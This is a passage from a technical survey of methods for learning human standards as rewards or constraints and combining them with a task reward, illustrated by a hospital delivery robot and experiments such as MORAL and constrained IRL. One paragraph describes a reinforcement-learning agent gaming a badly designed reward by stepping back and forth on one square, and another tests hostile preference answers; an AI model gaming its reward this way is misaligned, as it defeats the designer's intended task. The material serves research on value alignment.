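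The designer also has to restrict what the correction can contain. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach inverse reward correction, and accepts any correction that makes the expert's policy optimal when added to the known reward. Every reward that fits the behaviour therefore supplies a correction, because the designer can subtract R_env from it. For example, a correction of +1 per step and −2.94 for crossing fits the hospital's trips by cancelling the penalty for walking. Holding R_env fixed reduces the ambiguity only if the designer also rules out corrections of this kind, perhaps by allowing only penalties for crossing.

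Even a restricted correction can compensate for mistakes in R_env. If a step really costs the couriers 1.5 points, their penalty for crossing is 8.94, but a designer who assumes a cost of 1 infers 6.94. Under the summed reward, the detour is still better by 2.94 points in the first hospital, so the robot behaves correctly there. But if the detour took 6.5 extra steps, the couriers would usually cross and the robot would go round.

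### When the designer does not know the task reward

When nobody has written down the task reward, one solution is to learn it from recordings of people doing the task where the standard doesn't apply. Scobee and Sastry (2019) did this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They applied maximum entropy IRL to recordings of people crossing an empty space, which gave a reward based on distance. They then held that reward fixed and inferred an obstacle from later recordings of people walking round it. The hospital could similarly record couriers in an empty wing to learn the penalty they place on each step, then attribute any difference in their behaviour near occupied wards to the patients.

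A designer may instead have a trained robot whose reward is lost or private. In *MEREQ*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) infer a correction to that reward, called a residual reward, from a person's interventions. They assume that the robot's existing policy maximises the unknown reward plus an entropy bonus. Such a policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected return, including later entropy bonuses, and α is the weight on the bonus. This means that α times the logarithm of an action's probability equals Q minus a term that is the same for every action in that state. The algorithm can therefore get the information it needs about the unknown reward from the policy.

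The hospital figures show why this is enough. A robot trained on R_env with β = 1 crosses in 98.2 per cent of trips, so its log-odds for going round are −4. The couriers' log-odds are 2.94, so the difference is 6.94, the same penalty as before. The calculation doesn't use the reward of −1 per step, but it does require the robot's policy to have some randomness. A robot that always crossed would have log-odds of minus infinity, so the designer could recover nothing from them.

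The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy under supervision. The expert takes over when the robot departs from what she prefers, and hands back control when she is comfortable. Stop if she controls the robot for less than a chosen share of the time.
2. Run the policy in a simulator and compare its features with those in the expert's stretches of control. Adjust the residual reward's weights by the difference.
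3. Retrain the policy using the original policy and the new residual reward. Return to step 2 until the weights settle, then to step 1.

Chen and colleagues also count some of the time without interventions as evidence of approval. If the robot drives for 20 steps before the courier grabs it, the algorithm might treat the first 16 as acceptable and exclude the last four, when she was presumably becoming worried. It would also treat those 16 steps as acceptable if she wasn't watching.

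They tested the method in simulation and on real tasks, with both artificial experts and people, and report that it needed fewer interventions than the alternatives. Experts also intervene in the situations that the robot's existing reward leads it into, which is where the designer most needs to know the experts' standard. By contrast, a courier who walks her own rounds may never go near a corridor that the robot would take to earn more reward.

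### Inferring a prohibition instead of a penalty

A finite penalty means that a long enough detour would justify waking the patients. If the couriers treat sleep as a limit, the designer can try to infer the limit itself. Scobee and Sastry keep the known reward fixed and look for the constraint C that makes the recorded trips most likely:

P(trip | C) = exp(β × return) / Z(C) if C allows the trip, and 0 otherwise

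Z(C) is the sum of exp(β × return) over all trips that C allows. The reward and the recordings are fixed, so among constraints that allow every recorded trip, only Z(C) affects the likelihood. The best constraint therefore removes as much of the model's probability as possible without forbidding any recorded trip. Banning the ward removes 98.2 per cent of the probability and makes each detour 56 times as likely.

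This inference doesn't require recordings of anyone breaking the rule. R_env predicts the route an unconstrained courier would take, and the fact that real couriers don't take it is evidence of a constraint.

The hospital's five crossings are a serious problem for the method, because it assigns zero probability to any trip that violates a constraint. A single crossing is enough to keep it from inferring a ban on the ward, even if thousands of other trips go around. The designer would first have to find and remove the mistaken crossings. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this problem and suggest extending the method to constraints that people usually respect.

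The method must also limit the constraints it considers, because if every combination of states and actions were a candidate, the most likely constraint would ban everything the experts didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only bans on a single state, action or feature. They repeatedly add the ban that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when another ban would hardly improve the match between predicted and recorded trips. They prove that this greedy search removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of bans of the same size.

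The test used a 9-by-9 grid and 100 simulated demonstrations. The algorithm found a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then a forbidden state. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom right corner would hardly ever make that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very permissive stopping rule, the algorithm matched the demonstrations closely but added many false bans.

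In the obstacle study, 16 volunteers walked to a fixed goal. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide and inferred which were forbidden. They found an obstacle in the centre, but identified only some of its squares and also marked three squares elsewhere as forbidden. Forbidding the obstacle squares they found was enough to make visits to the rest of the obstacle unlikely.

Testing bans one at a time becomes impractical when states and actions are continuous. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of bans with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 for allowed actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. Training alternates between two steps:

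1. Train a policy that earns as much known reward as possible while almost never taking actions that the network forbids.
2. Raise ζ for what the experts do and lower it for what the policy does.

The two adjustments in the second step cancel where the policy behaves like the experts, but ζ falls where the policy takes a high-reward shortcut that the experts avoid. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, which favours the fewest restrictions that explain the recordings. The method learns from the agent's own practice in a simulator, so the designer doesn't have to know the transition probabilities.

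One test used a badly designed reward. An agent was supposed to drive round a track and earned 3 points for each marked square it drove onto, but it could earn more by stepping back and forth on one square. After learning a constraint from an expert who drove round the track, the agent reached the expert's level. It also reached expert level in two physics simulations that rewarded distance. Moving backwards was easier than moving forwards in these simulations, but the experts never went further back than a set line.

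A simpler method, which adds log ζ to the reward and trains ζ as the discriminator in adversarial imitation, did equally well in these tests. The methods' results differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to Ant with two legs disabled and to a simple point robot with a different reward, for moving in a circle. For the point robot, they retrained the constraint on position alone, since it has little else in common with Ant.

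Only the method by Anwar and colleagues brought the new robots to expert level. With the simpler method and a plain classifier, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both methods forbade too much. Counting violations alone would not have shown this, because a robot that never moves also commits none.

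### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Learning a constraint this way involves three nested problems: finding the cost of each action, a multiplier μ that sets how strongly the cost counts against the reward, and a policy. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls when the policy's cost is below the limit.

In the hospital example, suppose we count each crossing as 1 and limit the robot to 0.05 crossings per trip, the couriers' actual rate. If the robot's choices are as noisy as the couriers', the multiplier that just meets this limit is 6.94. The robot then behaves as if its reward included a penalty of 6.94 per crossing, which equals the correction term.

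*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) used this connection to remove one of the three problems. Suppose the set of possible costs is closed under scaling, meaning that if it contains c, it also contains μc for every μ ≥ 0. Then the algorithm can replace any separate choice of c and μ with the single cost μc. The multiplier is therefore unnecessary during learning, and the problem becomes ordinary IRL with a known reward held fixed.

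A network with outputs between 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition, because multiplying its output by 10 may take it above 1. Hugessen and colleagues therefore used a network whose output had no upper limit and penalised it for assigning costs to anything in the expert's recordings. They also estimated future reward and future cost separately, and periodically reset part of the networks so that early training would not bias them.

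Hugessen and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on position, and trained five copies of each version for 5 million steps. They compared it with an earlier implementation of Anwar and colleagues' approach, measuring the reward each agent earned before its first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. They summarized each measure across the robots with four statistics. The full version was significantly better than the earlier implementation on all four statistics for reward and on three for violations. A basic version without the extra changes was also significantly better on three of the statistics for violations, but its improvement in reward was not consistently significant.

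Results varied a good deal between robots, and some version of the new method clearly earned more reward, with a comparable rate of violations, on only three of the five. The methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which could account for some of the difference, so Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that ordinary IRL is always better. Their results do show that a separate multiplier isn't needed for good performance in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

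They also tested demonstrations that contained violations, which Scobee and Sastry's method can't use. On Half-Cheetah, 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained violations. The new method and the earlier one both kept violations near zero in all three cases. The new method earned more reward, but the difference was significant only at 20 per cent.

### Corrections and constraints in a new environment

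Without the multiplier, the penalty can't adjust to a new environment. If the robot moves to a hospital where the detour adds 10 steps, keeping to a budget of 0.05 crossings per trip raises the multiplier from 6.94 to 12.94. A stored correction stays at 6.94, so the robot crosses the ward. Yue and colleagues study this difference and compare it with what learning each representation requires.

They consider a learner that can query any state and action, and receive an example of the next state and of what the expert would do. For S states, A actions, rewards up to R_max, discount factor γ and target accuracy ε, their upper bounds on the number of queries, ignoring logarithms, are

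correction: 4γ² R_max² S A / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

constraint: γ² σ² S A / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

The constraint's bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. It also contains σ, which grows when the experts' choices and the alternatives earn similar rewards. To learn a constraint, the learner has to estimate whether each unused action would have earned more than the expert's own. It penalizes only the actions that would have, because the expert must have avoided those due to a constraint. Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a constraint always needs more data, but the experiments agree with them.

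Yue and colleagues use two paths, one of which passes through an unsafe state, to show how a correction that works in one environment can fail in another. In the first environment, the unsafe path earns 2 and the safe one earns 1. A correction of −1 − b, for any small positive b, lowers the unsafe path's total to 1 − b, so the agent takes the safe path. In the second environment, the unsafe path earns 2 + b and the safe one earns 1 − b. The same correction lowers the unsafe path's total only to 1, which is more than 1 − b, so the agent takes the unsafe path.

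Their theorem states when this happens under a hard constraint, one that the agent must never break. It assumes that some actions are both forbidden and tempting in the old environment and in the new one. Let Q(a) be the return from taking action a in the old environment and then following the expert, counting both the known reward and the correction. Moving to the new environment changes this return by

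gain(a) = the entry for a of (I − γP′π′)⁻¹ [r′ − r + γ(P′π′ − Pπ)Q]

Here r is the known reward, π is the expert's policy and P gives the transition probabilities. The primes mark the new environment, and I is the identity matrix. A correction with these Q values leads to unsafe behaviour if there is a state where the following conditions hold:

- The expert's action had at least as high a Q as the forbidden action in the old environment.
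- The expert's action also had at least as high a Q as every other action there.
- The forbidden action's gain exceeds the expert's action's gain by more than the expert's action used to lead.
- The forbidden action's gain exceeds every other action's gain by more than that action used to lead.

The last two conditions mean that the forbidden action has the highest return after the move. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen, but the formula for the gain shows that a new reward, new dynamics and the resulting change in the expert's policy can each cancel the correction.

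In a worked example, an agent with γ = 0.7 travels through a grid of 2 by 5 squares to a goal worth 10. The direct route goes straight up through a forbidden square. With a correction of −3 on that square, going up is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 and stepping aside is worth 2.401, so the agent steps aside. Yue and colleagues then raise the goal's reward to 20 and make movement from four squares partly random. Going up is now worth 6.8 and stepping aside 4.046, so the agent enters the forbidden square. The higher reward alone would have caused this, since stepping aside would be worth only 4.802 without the random movement.

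A correction of −100 would have kept the agent safe in both versions. The theorem shows that some corrections fail, but a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain works like a ban. However, recordings from one environment don't justify such a penalty. The couriers' 95 detours lead to an estimate of 6.94, and a designer who raises it to 100 is adding a belief that the couriers would never trade sleep for time.

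Yue and colleagues prove that, under a hard constraint, a correctly inferred cost keeps the agent away from every action that is forbidden and tempting in both environments. The guarantee doesn't cover forbidden actions that didn't tempt the experts in the old environment. If another ward lay far from every courier's route, the learner would not need to assign it a cost to explain the couriers' behavior. If a new layout then made that ward a shortcut, the robot would be unsafe even with a perfectly learned constraint.

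They also bound how much reward the agent loses by using a transferred constraint. The bound is small when the two environments have similar dynamics and the inferred cost is accurate. They assume that the true constraint is the same in both and that agents explore every permitted part of the environment.

The experiments used four grids of 7 by 7 squares. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in the original environments and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones, and the chance of a random move rose from 5 to 10 per cent. In the original environments, agents with corrections converged faster than agents with constraints. In the new ones, agents with corrections entered forbidden squares, while agents with constraints learned to avoid them and approached the expert's reward.

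These are large changes in reward, so a separate test raised the goal's value gradually in one grid without changing the dynamics. It used a soft constraint, which allows a small total cost. The correction was safe with the goal at 1, 1.2 and 1.4 but unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The constraint was safe at all six values. On Half-Cheetah, agents with a correction broke the position limit when the reward was increased by just 10 per cent and the observations were noisy. The constraint transferred better, but this test doesn't separate the effects of the reward and the noise.

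A soft constraint can also fail when the dynamics change. In another example from Yue and colleagues, entering a square has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, ignoring a discount that applies equally to both. A learned cost of 0.85 is over the budget, so it is enough to forbid the square. In a new environment, the agent reaches the square in only 90 per cent of attempts, so the expected cost of an attempt is 0.765 under the learned value and 0.9 under the true one. The agent makes the attempt because 0.765 is within the budget, but the true expected cost exceeds it.

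All these comparisons assume that the standard really is a constraint. The hospital figures show what happens when it may not be:

| Extra steps in the detour | Robot with a correction of 6.94 | Robot with a ban on crossing | Trips round by couriers who weigh steps against sleep | Trips round by couriers who keep a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Goes round | Goes round | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | Goes round | Goes round | 72% | 95% |
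| 10 | Crosses | Goes round | 4.5% | 95% |

When the detour adds 10 steps, the correction matches what couriers would do if they weigh steps against patients' sleep, but not if they keep a limit. A ban would be too strict for couriers who make that trade-off. If medicine is urgent, a robot that always takes the detour could do more harm than one that occasionally wakes a patient.

A change in reward can also be just a change of units. Suppose the new hospital awards 20 points for a delivery and deducts 2 per step, with everything else the same. Crossing now saves 8 points, so the robot crosses, although nothing has changed for the patients or the couriers. The designer can correct this by doubling the penalty for crossing. But if the stakes have really risen, as they might for emergency medicine, doubling it would be a mistake. Yue and colleagues raise the value of the goal in their experiments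 but don't distinguish between these cases.

A designer may be able to use the simpler learning method and still transfer the result safely to a new environment. Hugessen and colleagues argue that the term they learn as a penalty is the constraint's cost times a multiplier, so the designer can use it as a constraint in the new environment and let the algorithm find a new multiplier there. On this view, the failures that Yue and colleagues found come from reusing the penalty with its old multiplier.

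Turning the learned correction into a ban on entering any square with a cost depends on the correction being zero wherever the experts' standards permit the robot to go. A correction that includes potential shaping has nonzero values in harmless places. These values cancel along a route when the agent adds them up as rewards, but the ban would forbid those places too. Hugessen and colleagues' penalty on costs in the experts' recordings helps with squares that the experts visited, but not with harmless squares that they never entered, so the designer has to check those separately.

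## Adding the two rewards and choosing the weight

A correction term needs no further weight. The couriers' trips already determine its size in the units of R_env, so the designer adds the penalty of 6.94 for crossing the ward. In the form (1 − λ) R_env + λ R_val, this corresponds to λ = 0.5, since halving both rewards changes no decision. If the inference was right, any other weight makes the robot stricter or laxer than the couriers. With λ = 0.7, for example, the robot would walk up to 16 extra steps to avoid the ward, while the couriers would walk about 7.

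The designer does have to choose λ when R_val comes from an inference that ignored R_env. If IRL returned −1 per step and −6.94 per crossing, the robot would, as before, accept detours of up to 6.94λ extra steps. The detour round the ward adds four steps, so the robot takes it only if λ exceeds 4/6.94, or about 0.58.

If IRL instead returned a penalty of 2.94 for crossing and nothing for steps, the threshold would be the same, because 2.94λ would have to exceed 4(1 − λ). But the two sums can lead to different behavior in other buildings. At λ = 0.9, the robot accepts detours of up to 6.2 extra steps with the first sum, which counts steps twice, and up to 26 with the second. A value of λ that works in one building may therefore be badly wrong in another.

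### Putting the rewards on a common scale

A learned reward may come out at a different scale each time, whereas a designer who writes both rewards by hand can give them the same units. The master's thesis *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021) shows this with a simulated robot in a burning warehouse, a 6-by-6 grid. R_env gives the robot 0.1 for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher and nothing for rescuing the six lost workers. Peschl used adversarial IRL to learn a rescue reward from 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 demonstrations. The robot learned to save nearly everyone in all four cases, but the returns under the learned reward were larger in magnitude when there were fewer demonstrations. With small sets, they also varied a good deal between runs on the same data.

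The range of useful weights was narrow. With λ at about 0.8, the robot saved all six workers and spent the rest of its time at the extinguisher. At 0.75 or below it failed to save everyone, and at 0.85 or above it spent much less time on the fire. If a new set of demonstrations doubled the size of the learned reward, leaving λ at 0.8 would have the same effect as raising it to 0.89, so the designer would have to search for λ again.

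Researchers have used two normalisations to deal with this. In Pac-Man, Noothigattu and colleagues gave both rewards about the same total weight. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) divides each learned reward by the size of the return it gives the policy imitating that expert. With either method, doubling the learned reward, or multiplying it by any other positive constant, no longer matters. Other changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same can still matter, as the hospital example shows. The table gives the λ above which the robot goes round, for the two versions of R_val that fit the couriers' trips equally well.

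| Scaling of R_val | Crossing −2.94, steps 0 | Crossing −6.94, steps −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Same total weight as R_env | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Divided by the couriers' average return | 0.17 | 0.92 |

The two versions differ only by potential shaping, which is harmless in an unscaled sum. But shaping changes the total return and the total of the weights, so it changes the number each normalisation divides by. In the bottom row, the couriers' average return is −0.147 under the first version and −8.15 under the second. Under the first version, the size of the penalty also cancels out, because dividing any penalty by 5 per cent of itself gives 20. If the couriers had never crossed, the designer would be dividing by zero.

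Giving both rewards the same total weight also makes the penalty for crossing depend on numbers that are irrelevant to the choice of route. R_env has weights of 10 for a delivery and 1 for a step, which total 11. If the hospital raised the reward for a delivery to 100, the penalty for crossing would rise to 101 under the first version, although both routes end in a delivery. Normalising is a sensible way to find a starting value for λ, but the designer still has to check what the robot gives up at that value. It may be easier to start from the behaviour. If the designer considers ten extra steps the longest acceptable detour, they can use the first, unscaled version of R_val and set λ to 10/12.94, or about 0.77.

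### What a weighted sum can reach

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. These policies make up the Pareto frontier. Maximising a weighted sum of the rewards can only find the policies on the frontier that give the highest sum for at least one choice of weights. These policies form the convex coverage set.

Suppose the hospital has a third route, along a side corridor. It takes 6 steps, so its return under R_env is 4, and it disturbs some patients, so it receives a penalty of 2 under R_val.

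| Route | R_env return | R_val return |
|---|---|---|
| Across the ward | 6 | −2.94 |
| Side corridor | 4 | −2 |
| Round the ward | 2 | 0 |

The side corridor is Pareto-optimal, since each of the other routes is worse on one of the two rewards. Its weighted sum is higher than that of crossing only if λ is above 0.68, and higher than that of going round only if λ is below 0.5. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the robot never takes the side corridor. If the corridor's penalty were 1 instead of 2, the robot would choose it for any λ between 0.51 and 0.67.

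A designer who wanted the quickest route with a disturbance of no more than 2 would get the side corridor. Peschl proves that, for any limit that can be met, some weighting reproduces the best policy under that limit, provided that the convex coverage set is the whole frontier. If a dent in the frontier leaves some policies out of that set, as it does here, there may be no such weighting.

Choosing a route at random fills the dent, at least on average. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to cross the ward or go round it averages 4 under R_env and −1.47 under R_val, which beats the side corridor. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) reports that weighted sums can recover the whole Pareto set when the agent may use any random policy, but that this assumption may be too strong in practice. In the hospital, the coin toss ties with both pure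 routes at λ = 0.58 and scores below one of them at every other value, so no weight makes it the single best choice. The average also matters little to the patients, because the robot still crosses the ward and wakes them on half its trips.

The same survey notes that evenly spaced weights don't always give evenly spaced solutions. The three hospital routes are an extreme case, with one behaviour below 0.58 and another above it. Noothigattu and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change in Pac-Man. A designer who tries λ at 0.1, 0.2 and so on may skip the only range where the behaviour changes.

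There is also a general argument for weighted sums. Peschl adapts Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from social choice theory, to agents that serve several experts. If the frontier has no dents, a policy is Pareto-optimal for all the experts exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their rewards. The theorem also assumes that the experts have similar knowledge of how the environment works. Two couriers who care equally about patients may disagree about a route because one wrongly believes the ward is empty, and no weighting of their rewards will correct that belief.

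A fixed λ weighs the two rewards the same way in all circumstances, but crossing a ward matters more when twenty patients are asleep than when two are. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that in such cases the underlying preference often stays the same while the importance of a feature changes. Their example is a kitchen robot that should keep away from a hot stove but can ignore one that is off. Their method learns how context changes each feature by showing people two situations and asking in which one the robot respects that feature better. It then learns the trade-offs between the adjusted features. With simulated users, it matched the accuracy of the alternatives with a tenth as many comparisons of overall preference. In a study with 12 people, participants could teach it their own preferences. For the hospital, this suggests keeping λ fixed and making the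 penalty for crossing the ward depend on how many patients are asleep.

### Ethics shaping

The second reward need not be a fixed function. In ethics shaping, Wu and Lin recompute it during training as the agent's policy changes. They first build a human policy from recorded pairs of states and actions:

P_H(a|s) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over the other actions j)

Here Δ(s,a) is how often people took action a in state s, minus the average count for the actions available there. C is the confidence in the recordings, which Wu and Lin set to 0.95. The formula treats every recording as a vote on which action is best, so P_H is more extreme than the frequencies. If people took the detour twice and crossed once, the detour gets a probability of 95 per cent. With 95 detours and 5 crossings, the probability of crossing is practically zero.

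The agent then receives R_env plus a shaping reward. This depends on D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's policy from the human policy in that state, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ:

- If the agent is likelier than people to take the action, and people take it with a probability below a small threshold, the agent loses c_n × D.
- If the agent is less likely than people to take the action, and people take it with a probability above a high threshold, the agent gains c_p × D.
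- Otherwise the shaping reward is zero.

The middle ground is meant to keep ordinary differences in route or speed from counting as ethical matters. But the penalty doesn't distinguish between actions that are rare because they are pointless and actions that people avoid because they are wrong.

The scale parameters c_n and c_p replace λ and have the same problem of scale. Suppose the robot crosses the ward in 98.2 per cent of trips, as it would under R_env alone with β = 1. With ten recorded trips, nine of them detours, D is about 23. With the full hundred trips, D is about 260, although the couriers' standard is much the same. A designer who collects more data therefore has to reduce c_n, or the penalty will far outweigh the task reward.

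Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulated worlds. In Grab a Milk, the robot learned to run into fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones, with little effect on how quickly training converged. It comforted more babies than the simulated people did because they reacted only to babies next to them, whereas reinforcement learning let the robot plan a route past several.

The second world is a road with other cars and injured cats. R_env subtracts 20 for a collision and adds 0.5 for driving straight, but does not depend on the cats. The simulated drivers avoid cats first and cars second. With ethics shaping, the agent hit far fewer cats than an ordinary agent, with no significant difference in reward or number of collisions. In the third world, the agent rescues confused elderly people from the traffic by driving through their positions. This is harder than avoiding cats, which can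 be done in many ways, because the agent must reach a specific position. With ethics shaping, it rescued many more people than an ordinary agent but earned slightly less reward.

In all three worlds, behaving ethically reduced the environment's reward only slightly, which favours any method of adding the two rewards. Wu and Lin also report the best results over different settings of c_n and c_p, so the experiments don't show how well a designer's first guess at these values would work.

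### Learning the weight from comparisons

Peschl and colleagues point out that ethics shaping handles only one expert and depends on hand-made features. Their method, multi-objective reinforced active learning (MORAL), uses neural networks, handles several experts, and learns the weights by asking someone to compare trajectories. It first runs adversarial IRL separately on each expert's demonstrations, which gives one reward per expert. The designer can add R_env as another reward. The agent then trains on the weighted sum w·r, where r is the list of rewards.

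The weights w are uncertain, so the method keeps a probability distribution over them. At the start, all non-negative weights with a length of at most 1 are equally likely. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the average weights under the current distribution, and train the agent on the resulting sum for a fixed number of steps.
2. During this training, sample pairs of the agent's own trajectories and keep the pair whose comparison promises to be most informative.
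3. Ask the expert which trajectory of that pair is better.
4. Update the distribution over the weights and return to step 1.

The update assumes that the expert prefers trajectory i to trajectory j with probability

exp(w·r(i)) / (exp(w·r(i)) + exp(w·r(j)))

where r(i) is the list of total rewards along trajectory i. As in Bayesian IRL, the new probability of each w is proportional to its starting probability times the probability of all the answers so far, and Markov chain Monte Carlo supplies the samples.

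In the hospital example, suppose λ could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely at first. The average is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.58, so the robot crosses the ward. A supervisor then compares a crossing with a detour and prefers the detour. With the unscaled R_val, the probability of that preference is 7 per cent if λ is 0.2, 37 per cent if it is 0.5 and 83 per cent if it is 0.8. After the update, the three values have probabilities of 5, 29 and 65 per cent. The average rises to 0.68, so the robot now takes the detour.

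The scale of the rewards still matters when the method learns the weights. In this example, if both rewards were ten times as large, the same answer would put 99.5 per cent of the probability on λ = 0.8, and the supervisor would find it hard to correct a careless answer. Peschl and colleagues normalise the learned rewards for this reason.

The method scores each pair of trips by calculating how much probability each of the two possible answers would remove from the distribution and taking the smaller figure. It then asks about the pair with the highest score. Comparing a crossing with a detour scores 0.42. Comparing a 4-step crossing with an 8-step crossing scores only 0.16, since the answer is fairly predictable whatever λ is. Two identical trips would score 0.5, the highest possible value, although the answer would reveal nothing. Even so, the rule did better in practice than choosing pairs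 at random. In one set of tests, asking 50 random questions gave worse results than asking 25.

### Results in the burning building

Peschl and colleagues first tested MORAL in a version of the burning warehouse, here called Emergency, with episodes of 75 steps. The demonstrations were 50 runs by a program trained to save as many people as possible. Another program answered 25 questions, always choosing the run that saved more people or, in a tie, the run with more time at the extinguisher.

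| | People saved, out of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.1 | 25 |
| Preference-only method | 5.62 | 12.3 | 1,000 |

The preference-only method learns a single reward network from comparisons, without demonstrations or R_env. The agent trained this way saved almost as many people as MORAL's but neglected the fire. Peschl and colleagues suggest that the network lost what it had learned about the fire as it was updated to save more people. MORAL was given the fire reward and 50 examples of rescuing, so it only had to learn the balance between them from its questions. The comparison therefore reflects this extra information as much as the method, and Peschl says that it needs care for this reason.

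Comparing MORAL with a manual search over λ is more informative, because both have the same two rewards available. MORAL came close to the best trade-offs the search found, without training a separate policy for every value of λ. Ten questions were enough for it to learn a policy that consistently saved everyone, though the policy spent less time at the extinguisher.

### Conflicting experts and hostile answers

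The second test, Delivery, has experts who disagree, whereas Emergency has a single norm. The agent has 50 steps on a 16 by 16 grid to deliver packages to 12 places, help 12 people and clean 12 dirty tiles. The grid also has eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. R_env gives 1 point per delivery. One set of demonstrations shows only helping and the other only cleaning, and the experts avoid the vases in both.

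Peschl and colleagues requested different ratios of deliveries, help and cleaning by giving each a priority of 1, 2 or 3, and used 25 questions for each combination. Most of the trained agents came very close to the requested ratio. None of the answers were about the vases. Some agents avoided them while still delivering a fair number of packages, but agents with more weight on deliveries broke more of them, because R_env contains no term for vases. Raising the weight on the task therefore weakened every standard the experts kept, including avoiding vases, which nobody had chosen to trade away.

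A further test used hostile answers, which always favoured the run that broke more vases. After 25 such answers, the agent still broke fewer vases than at the start of training. This is because, for fixed weights adding up to 1, the trained agent approximates a kind of average of the experts. The probability of each trajectory is proportional to the product of the experts' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. If two couriers both cross the ward on 5 per cent of trips, every weighting also gives 5 per cent, but if one crosses on 5 per cent and the other on 95 per cent, equal weights give 50 per cent, and the person answering the questions can move the figure either way.

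Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that this protection covers only what all the rewards have in common, and they ran the hostile test without R_env. Adding R_env would introduce a component that doesn't account for vases, and hostile answers could then shift weight to it. The hospital's R_env doesn't account for patients either, so a malicious supervisor who always preferred the faster trip could teach the robot to cross the ward.

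Peschl and colleagues also replaced some answers in Delivery with random ones. The mismatch with the requested ratios rose sharply when 10 per cent of answers were random, and more slowly as that share increased. With 30 per cent random answers, the chosen questions still did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. In the burning warehouse, Peschl found no significant drop in average performance with 30 per cent random answers, though results varied more between runs.

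### Simulated experts and later work

The demonstrators in these experiments were programs trained on a known reward, and the answers came from fixed rules. This guarantees that a reward for the norm exists and that IRL has a fair chance of finding it. Human couriers may follow standards that no such reward can express. Human errors also tend to be systematic, which random answers don't imitate. For example, a supervisor who watches recordings of trips may consistently overlook patients who wake after the robot has left. Peschl expected human demonstrations to differ only slightly from synthetic ones in worlds this simple, but noted that the difference has affected training in tasks with continuous movement.

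A fixed learned reward can also become unreliable in new situations. Peschl and colleagues found that performance fell when they trained a new agent on a reward from adversarial IRL, which suggests that the reward was tied to the situations the original agent visited. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *LEMUR* when they ran their own implementation of MORAL on simulated robots with continuous movement. On a one-legged hopper, MORAL's returns rose until midway through training and then declined steadily. They attribute the decline to the fixed rewards, which became unreliable as the agent moved away from the demonstrations.

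Their alternative, LEMUR, learns a separate reward from each teacher's comparisons and keeps updating it during training, recalculating the rewards of all stored experience after each update. It trains six policies with different weights, rather than one compromise, so each person can pick the one that suits them. In all four test environments, LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards. The scoring favours LEMUR, though, because each teacher's score came from the best of the six policies for that teacher, while MORAL's single policy was scored for both teachers.

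LEMUR needs many more answers than MORAL. The default is 3,900 per teacher, though 260 gave adequate results in one environment. In a small trial with human teachers, each gave 200 answers in under half an hour, but the teachers were the researchers themselves. Adikari and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted sum with a formula that gives most weight to the worst-off teacher, which did about as well as the weighted sum on a simulated running robot.

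Other recent work mostly keeps the weighted sum but differs in what must be learned. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns several rewards from one teacher's comparisons. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) assumes that people compare policies by a weighted sum whose weights are unknown, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives each expert its own weights on shared features.

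## Switching between policies or setting limits instead of adding

A designer can train a separate policy on each of the two rewards and switch between the policies, instead of training one policy on the sum of the rewards. Another option is to treat the experts' standards as a limit that no amount of task reward can outweigh.

### Policy orchestration

Noothigattu and colleagues switch between policies. In their method, called policy orchestration, an orchestrator decides at each step whether the agent follows the task policy, trained on R_env, or the constrained policy, trained on the reward inferred from demonstrations.

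The orchestrator is a contextual bandit. This is an algorithm that receives a few facts about the situation (the context), picks one of several options, gets a reward for it, and gradually learns which option earns most in which context. Here the options are the two policies. After a step that leads to state s′, the bandit's reward is

λ [r_val + γV_val(s′)] + (1 − λ) [r_env + γV_env(s′)]

r_val and r_env are the step's immediate rewards under R_val and R_env. V_val(s′) is the expected return under R_val if the constrained policy acts from s′ onwards, and V_env(s′) is the expected return under R_env if the task policy does. Without V_val and V_env, the bandit would not account for rewards after the current step.

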